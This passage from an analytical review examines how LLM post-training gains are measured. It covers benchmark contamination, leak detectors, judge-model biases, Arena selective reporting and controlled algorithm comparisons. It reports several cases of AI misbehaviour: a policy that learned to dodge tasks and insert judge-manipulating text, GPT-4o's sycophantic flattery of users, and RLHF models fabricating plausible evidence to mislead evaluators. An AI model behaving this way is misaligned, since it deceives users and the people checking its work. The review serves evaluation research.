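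*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also connects random rewards with clipping, and argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the responses are. The paper concludes that its training data is uncontaminated because none of the datasets appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weaker evidence than a partial-question test, because the list may leave out copies elsewhere on the web.

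The two teams' strongest claims do conflict. Wu and colleagues hold that the gains disappear once leakage is removed, while *Mirage or Method?* holds that leakage is not the underlying cause. The results on the Operation puzzles contradict Wu and colleagues' claim as a general rule, but leakage may still have contributed to the gains on MATH-500, where Qwen could recite more than half of the questions.

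In every row of the table above, correct rewards did better than random ones, and on the Logic puzzles only correct rewards helped. A random-reward run is therefore a useful control for measuring how much of a gain doesn't depend on the reward. For Qwen on MATH-500, the control accounts for 16.7 of the 30.2 points gained. The ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families.

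### Training directly on the test

Reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves would seem to be the worst form of leakage. Chen and colleagues measured its effect by training models with GRPO on a benchmark's training questions or on its test questions, and then testing both on the test questions. They call the relative difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

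where $P_{\text{test}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ are the accuracies of the models trained on test and training questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten evaluation runs, were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |

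Chen and colleagues conclude that a high score on unseen questions no longer shows that a model trained with reinforcement learning has generalised, but their results don't show overfitting. The skills learned from the training questions carried over almost perfectly to the test. An overfitted model does much better on questions it has trained on, yet the model trained on the test questions had no clear lead.

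The small gap makes sense because GRPO gives the model little information about each question. The model answered each question five times in each of five passes through the data, which gave it at most 25 right-or-wrong signals per question. Training on a tenth of the MATH training questions gave 73.6%, almost as much as training on all of them. This also suggests that the model was learning something general, such as how to present answers or avoid careless mistakes.

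Earlier leakage could also explain the results. If Qwen had already memorised part of MATH in pretraining, seeing the questions again would add little. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because both trained models beat the untrained one. That argument fails because *Spurious Rewards* found that scores can rise sharply even on a benchmark that Qwen had very probably seen. Chen and colleagues also found small gaps with Llama-3-8B and on medical and logic questions, which is better evidence that leakage in Qwen does not fully explain the results.

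Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave a very different result. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% after SFT on the test questions, 42.0% after SFT on training questions with worked reasoning, and 23.6% after SFT on training questions with answers alone. Memorisation clearly had a large effect. However, all three scores are below the 68.8% the model scored before fine-tuning, so the SFT runs damaged the model and are a poor guide to how well SFT normally generalises. On HeadQA, a fourth benchmark, the reported scores before training match those after SFT on the test questions to two decimal places for both model sizes, so one set is probably a copying error.

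Chen and colleagues also tried to show that the trained models' skills were brittle. They trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. It is plausible that the gain shrinks as the problems become less similar, but a loss of 2.5 points is only two questions out of 80, too few to show that training did harm.

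In another test, the researchers changed a mathematical rule within each problem, for example by redefining the order of operations. Accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. The models often applied the usual rule instead of the new one. The paper gives no score for the untrained model on the changed problems, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused this weakness or the model already had it.

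### Detecting leaks after reinforcement learning

A developer who trains on test questions may not disclose it, so researchers have tried to detect such training from the model. They usually report a detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen training question a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The oldest detectors of leaked questions use the probability that a model assigns to a text, because pretraining and SFT make training texts more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own responses, so it leaves a weaker trace. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), such a detector had an AUC of 0.49 on MATH-500 before Qwen2-7B had trained on the questions. The AUC rose to 0.66 after one pass of SFT and 0.91 after two, but it rose far less after RLVR on the same questions.

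Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that a model's responses to a question become more alike after it has trained on that question. Their detector generates many responses to a question and measures how many edits would turn each one into the response most similar to it. It then averages the smallest of these numbers, and a low average suggests that the question was in the training data. The detector's average AUC across eight models was 0.70.

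*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the network's internal activity before and after removing important details from a question. On the model LIMR, the detector reached an AUC of 0.80 and caught 46% of the training questions while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 19% for Eurus and 4% for OLMo, where it did no better than guessing.

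Even the LIMR result would be hard to use on individual questions. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions had leaked. The detector would correctly flag 23 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the 450 clean ones, so about half of the flagged questions would be clean. The error rates are also uncertain, because Gwak and colleagues tested only 30 training questions and 30 new ones for each model.

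Contamination detectors that do well in one test often do poorly in another. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a detector called Self-Critique and reported AUCs up to 30% higher than those of earlier methods. But its AUC averaged 0.51 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and Gwak and colleagues measured 0.70 on Eurus, 0.44 on LIMR and 0.42 on OLMo.

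One likely cause is the choice of comparison questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported accuracy of detectors for language models is largely an artefact of how researchers built the two sets being compared. Gwak and colleagues took their new questions from AIME 2026 and the training questions from each model's own dataset, so a detector could partly be recognising the source of a question. Zhang and colleagues' tests on released models have the same weakness. On one of those models, a standard detector had an AUC of 0.28, so it separated the two sets fairly well but in the wrong direction. The sets must therefore have differed in something besides whether the model had trained on them.

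Testing a whole benchmark is easier than testing single questions, because weak evidence adds up. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest leaked share that an audit can detect four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions, and $e$ is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.74. The audit could then detect leakage in a 500-question benchmark if at least 15% of the questions had leaked. For the 30 questions of AIME, about 61% would need to have leaked. These figures are rough because the formula assumes plenty of comparable clean questions, and Shihab and colleagues found that the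 sample sizes it gave were unreliable when they were small.

An audit may find no evidence of leakage only because it is too weak to detect it. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the right conclusion. Further training can also hide a leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), most detectors did worse after reinforcement learning, even when that training used only clean questions. A model that memorised a benchmark during supervised fine-tuning could therefore look less contaminated after reinforcement learning while keeping some of the benefit of memorising it.

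## Can human raters or a judge model settle whether a model improved?

Tasks such as writing a letter or giving advice have no answer key that could leak into training, but without one, a program can't mark the responses. Developers instead ask people or a judge model (a language model used as a grader) to compare the new model's responses with another model's. The raters' preferences are evidence of improvement only if the raters can tell better responses from ones that merely look better, and post-training can make that harder.

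### How to compute a win rate

Developers usually report such comparisons as a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how this worked in AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 instructions. The new model and a fixed baseline each responded to every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gave the probability $f_i$ that the new model's response to instruction $i$ was better, and the win rate was the average:

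$$\text{win rate}=100\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i$$

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate is their average, 60%. Swapping the two models changes it to 40%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. With human raters, $f_i$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually one half for a tie.

A win rate measures how often a model wins but not by how much. A model that is slightly better on every instruction could score 100%, while one that is far better on half of them and slightly worse on the rest would score 50%. The win rate also depends on the opponent, the instructions and the judge, so win rates from two papers are comparable only if all three match.

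On the public website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. A model rated $\Delta$ points above another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of their contests, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 51.4% for a 10-point lead.

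### Rewarding the same fault twice

A judge can expose a fault in a reward model only if it does not share that fault. Suppose the reward model gives extra credit for an irrelevant feature, such as length or a confident tone, so training produces more of it. If response quality stays the same, the feature increases by $\Delta$, and the judge's score rises by $c$ for each unit of the feature, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the new model a win rate of $\sigma(c\Delta)$. With $c\Delta=0.5$, the win rate is 62%, although the responses are no better. The win rate would be 50% if the judge ignored the feature and lower if the judge penalised it.

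Length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. They grouped the responses into bands 20 tokens wide and measured the rise in reward within each band to see how much of the gain came from something other than longer responses. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. A set of language-model judges compared the resulting models with the supervised model on 500 prompts per dataset.

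| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of 8 supervised responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions and answers) | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because PPO raised the average length on WebGPT from 100 to 230 tokens and few responses from the two models fell into the same length band. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%. The win rates are better evidence, because on all three datasets the learned reward did about as well as a rule that doesn't depend on what a response says.

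Length alone did not determine the judges' preferences, however. On WebGPT, the policy rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while the longest of eight supervised responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its responses with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive. Much of the extra length from ordinary PPO also did not raise the win rate. Rescaling the rewards during training shortened responses from 230 to 128 tokens, and they still won 49% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model.

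The problem came mainly from the reward model. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two responses but did not correct for length, because people in their data had also preferred longer responses. This became a problem once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues compared the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, with its own ordinary responses. Telling it to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

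Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the new model and the baseline. The $\theta$ terms are their overall strengths, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which affects some models more than others. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

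For example, if the length term is +0.6 on a typical instruction and the other terms add up to −0.4, the uncorrected win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so an apparent win becomes a loss.

After the correction, the verbose and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% and 41.9%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance ($p=0.07$). One older version of GPT-4 moved up 20 places. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

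The regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so it also removes credit that longer responses deserve. A developer could also exploit it by cutting off responses to instructions that a model handles badly, because the regression would then attribute the losses to short length. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on $\phi$ to prevent this. The regression does not correct for other superficial influences, such as a judge's preference for lists.

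### Judge models in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges have a less consistent preference for length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models, including several released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with expert human verdicts, the correlation between a response's extra length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The test used ordinary responses, so it does not show how judges treat deliberate padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested expanded responses. Llama and two other judges favoured the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). If a new algorithm makes responses longer, the choice of judge could decide whether it appears to help.

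Some judges also favour the response shown first, or the one shown second. In Norman and colleagues' experiments, this position bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Two judges with a bias above 10 points still gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when they repeated a comparison, so a judge can be highly consistent and still biased. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders, but this also needs testing, because *Judging the Judges* found that a position-swap strategy reduced the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on an adversarial test set.

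Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the order of the responses hardly changed the verdicts of language-model judges from 2026, but did change those of all eight typed decision models they tested. Typed decision models return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Developers have a strong incentive to use typed decision models because they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges.

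A judge's rate of agreement with people can also mislead. In Norman and colleagues' results, agreement of 85% on MT-Bench goes with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the paper attributes all of it to chance. If each response in a pair wins half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people judged equal, while kappa seems to include them. Ties matter when comparing algorithms, since two policies trained from the same model will often give equally good responses.

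A judge that matches people's preferences may still be poor at recognising correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human verdicts on MT-Bench almost equally often, 84% and 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, they scored 66% and 96%.

Judge models may also favour their own writing. *UDA* (2025) reports that models rated their own answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. Part of such a gap can be deserved. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model much better than its opponent is right to prefer its own answers every time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with separate gold judgments of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers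 and found that stronger models favoured themselves more, but that much of this preference was justified. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the unjustified part.

If two algorithms start from the same model, a judge model's preference for text like its own should affect both about equally and mostly cancel out when they are compared, unless only one of them trained on the judge's writing or scores.

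### Training a policy to please a judge

Testing a judge on fixed responses can miss faults that a policy finds during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a design much like Gao and colleagues' reward-model simulation. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used the smaller models' scores as the reward in GRPO.

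Training with small judges that gave a score immediately led to ordinary over-optimisation. With small judges that reasoned first, the gold score rose along with the training reward, even on new prompts, which met the usual criteria for success. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policy had learned to avoid the task and add text that led the judge to approve. This happened even though the gold judge's instructions contained a rule meant to stop responses from manipulating the score.

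The trick also worked on a judge that played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above far stronger models. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses, and a judge from another developer might have been a better check. The small judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses gave little warning, because after fine-tuning the two kinds of small judge differed much less on that measure than the policies trained with them differed from each other.

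### Selective reporting in Chatbot Arena

Human votes avoid the quirks of a judge model, but developers can still choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 2 million Arena contests and found that some companies could test many private variants of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

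In a test of this effect, two identical copies of one model, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to a win rate of 53% instead of 50%.

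The paper's own simulation produced larger figures, but they are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20, although testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers' simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread they had chosen themselves. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical models after 3,000 votes each added only about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. LMArena nevertheless agreed to mark some scores as provisional. If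 a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the mark stays until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes.

New votes do remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. The deeper disagreement is about variants that Arena users really do prefer. The operators think finding these variants is part of what a benchmark is for. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will fit their models to Arena users' tastes without making them better in general. In one of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in supervised fine-tuning from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a judge model and 500 fixed prompts, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. It is still good evidence that training on prompts like those in a benchmark can produce a large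 gain that does not carry over to other tasks.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argued that the operators' first reply on social media had missed the main point. If companies can test dozens of models and hide all but the best score, they have a reason to game the scoring, and the public loses useful information about the other models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

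A developer can also get a favourable result from its own users and still release a worse model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations of areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No evaluation in the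 release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes.

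The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, that preference would have affected both the training and the test, just as a shared bias toward longer answers can affect both a reward model and a judge model. Testing with real people does not remove this bias if their immediate approval is also used as the training reward.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and let volunteers try some models before release.

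### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a more serious problem: RLHF made people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

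The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, the reward was passing the two simplest unit tests, which imitated the way people check programs. 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged responses to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each response came from the model before or after RLHF. They had 3 minutes for a QuALITY question and 10 minutes for a program.

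The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer as right, and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After | Wrong verdicts, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

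The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

Before RLHF, the QuALITY evaluators already got more than 40% of two-way choices wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had 3 minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

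In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR 2026 blog-track post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study's code and found that the policy received only the beginning of each QuALITY passage. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. In APPS, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

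They first reproduced the original training result for QuALITY with the general reward: the reward rose but accuracy did not. Next they gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%.

One of Chandna and colleagues' runs contradicts their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in this experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The full passage clearly made the task learnable, but the change of model or prompt must also have helped stop accuracy from falling.

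They did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward or rerun the APPS training, so their result does not show whether the repaired model would have misled people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong.

The original researchers replied that they had used flawed reward models on purpose, because real evaluators do not have time to check long documents either. They added that shortening inputs is common in RLHF software, and that they had never directly rewarded deception. But their paper describes the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention the shortened passages. The human results are still good evidence that a policy can learn to win approval for wrong answers when neither it nor its reward model can find the right ones, though they are weak evidence of how often this happens in RLHF with adequate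 information.

### What good human evaluation requires

Human evaluation is the best evidence when the goal is a reaction from people, as with tone or clarity, and when developers need to find faults that no test covers. In the review before the GPT-4o update, the only warning was the expert testers' unease, and Liu and colleagues found their policy's trick by reading its responses. For factual or technical correctness, human approval is useful only if the raters can check the answer.

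Raters should not know which model wrote which response, and they should see the responses in random order. In Wen and colleagues' study, no evaluator saw the same question twice, because seeing it again could have made the later response easier to judge.

Raters also need the source material and enough time to use it. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, whose verdicts were far more reliable than those of one person with 3 minutes. Expertise helps too, but it cannot replace thorough checking. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark uses about 34. Their verdicts on the same programs correlated at only 0.63, which is a reason to have several experts judge each response.

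Expert comparisons take many hours when the difference between two models is small. If one model's true win rate is 55%, it takes about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10 minutes each, that is 130 hours of expert work, which a developer might arrange for a final comparison but not for every checkpoint.

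## Do the algorithms differ when everything else is held equal?

A controlled comparison uses several algorithms to train the same model on the same data with the same software. Such comparisons have found little reliable difference between most variants of DPO or, in small experiments, between most variants of GRPO. Broader changes, such as training on fresh responses instead of recorded ones, have helped in several independent experiments. Rankings of individual algorithms are less dependable because they can change with model size, the task and even the rule for reading the model's answers.

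### Eight algorithms in one framework

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms in the OXRL framework, using about 240 training runs that cost roughly $705 in computing time. Every run started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model and used the training problems of GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's own solutions. DPO and its relatives IPO, KTO and SimPO used recorded pairs of the model's own answers. Three versions of GRPO used answers that the model generated during training. SGRPO is the ordinary version of GRPO, with a separate ratio for each token. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K's test questions.

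| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 19.3 points above SimPO. Li also tested these two models on MATH, along with models trained by SFT, DPO and KTO. The best and worst of the five were only 0.54 points apart on MATH and 0.47 points apart on three tests of general reasoning.

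Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used in training. The results support this, but they don't show that the algorithms are equally good at teaching harder mathematics, because none of the models was trained on it. On the general tests, every trained model stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained one, so there were no gains to compare. On MATH, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. SimPO's rise from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH is therefore probably due to chance.

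Even on GSM8K, the algorithms may differ partly in how well they teach a model to answer in the format the test expects. Li measured 31.2% for the instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model before any further training, and none of the eight algorithms raised the score above 58.0%. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) used different test settings and reports 61.1% for the same model before further training, which is higher than the score of any model Li trained.

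### Nineteen comparisons with plain DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 other losses from the same family, using five seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which combines learning from preferences with SFT, had the highest average, at 53.9%, and SimPO had the lowest, at 38.2%.

With so many comparisons, chance alone can easily produce an apparent winner. The usual 5% threshold means that a test of two equally good methods has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

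$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}=0.64$$

or 64%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 19 comparisons with DPO, the threshold becomes 0.05/19, or about 0.26%. The correction works even if the tests are not independent. That matters here because all 19 comparisons use the same five DPO runs, so bad luck in those runs would make every other method look better.

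None of the 19 losses beat plain DPO at the corrected threshold, and SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points with a p-value of 1.3%, meaning that two equally good methods would differ by at least this much in 1.3% of such experiments. This lead would have been significant without the correction, as would the 3.9-point lead of another variant, DPOP. A paper that compared only ORPO with DPO could therefore have reported a significant gain.

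But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the algorithms perform equally well. An ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's lead, calculated from Li's averages and standard deviations, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. If the true lead were 4.1 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it at the corrected threshold more often than not. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, which is far too optimistic. By the usual formula, an 80% chance requires a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, or around 7 points with the variation between seeds that Li found.

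Two apparent wins are also more than one would expect by chance. If all 19 loss functions were as good as DPO, ordinary significance tests would produce about half a false win on average, since half of the false positives would favour DPO. The experiment therefore shows that no variant is reliably much better than DPO at its default settings on this task, although ORPO or DPOP could still be a few points better.

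### Runs that were identical by mistake

After most of the experiments, Li discovered that different seeds had produced identical runs. OXRL is built on the PyTorch library, whose component for shuffling training data uses seed 0 unless it is given another number. OXRL did not give it one, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% at 1.5 billion parameters with each of three seeds. Readers could mistake a standard deviation of zero in a results table for unusual stability.

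After Li fixed the fault, the three DPO runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, so the single data order used in the original runs had inflated its score by almost 5 points. The ranking of the five offline methods (those that learn from recorded data) did not change at this model size. Li also reran some experiments at 3 billion parameters, where two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

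The fault leaves some doubt about the other results. At 7 billion parameters, the reported standard deviations for SFT, DPO and SimPO are still zero, so each score is effectively from a single run. Li also reports that for 12 of the 20 DPO-family losses, all five seeds ended training with exactly the same loss value. Yet every method in the results table has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points in accuracy, which identical models would be unlikely to produce, and the significance tests depend on those standard deviations.

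### SimPO's rise from last to first

The ranking of the offline methods almost reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. SimPO went from last to first, and SFT from first to last. Li attributes this to larger models having enough capacity that the methods differ mainly in how well they teach the answer format.

The training method also changed with model size. Li's main comparison updated all the weights in models of up to 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, because full training did not fit on the available hardware. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and got nearly the same scores, with SimPO at 6.90% in both cases. This makes LoRA a less likely cause, though it could have a different effect on a larger model.

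The check is also weak because the 3-billion-parameter scores are a poor measure of mathematical ability. The untrained model scored 10.7% under a strict rule, which accepts an answer only in the required format, and 62.9% under a flexible rule, which looks for the answer elsewhere in the response. SFT raised the strict score by about 7 points in the original run but lowered the flexible score by 19.

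At 7 billion parameters, the choice of rule decides which method wins:

| Method (7B) | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Neither rule is clearly right, because the strict rule misses correct answers in the wrong format and the flexible rule may pick up a number that the model wrote after its answer. If we take each method's higher score, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, which is too little to show a real difference when each method was run only once. SFT's fall from first to last is better supported, because it appears under both rules.

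SimPO's settings may explain its poor results on small models. Its loss takes the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected answers, multiplies it by $\beta$ and sets a target margin of $\gamma$. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, so the difference must reach 5 to meet the target. A typical token in the preferred answer would then be $e^5$, or about 150, times as probable as one in the rejected answer. Few pairs can come close, so the loss keeps pushing hard even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Other settings might have changed SimPO's ranking at every model size.

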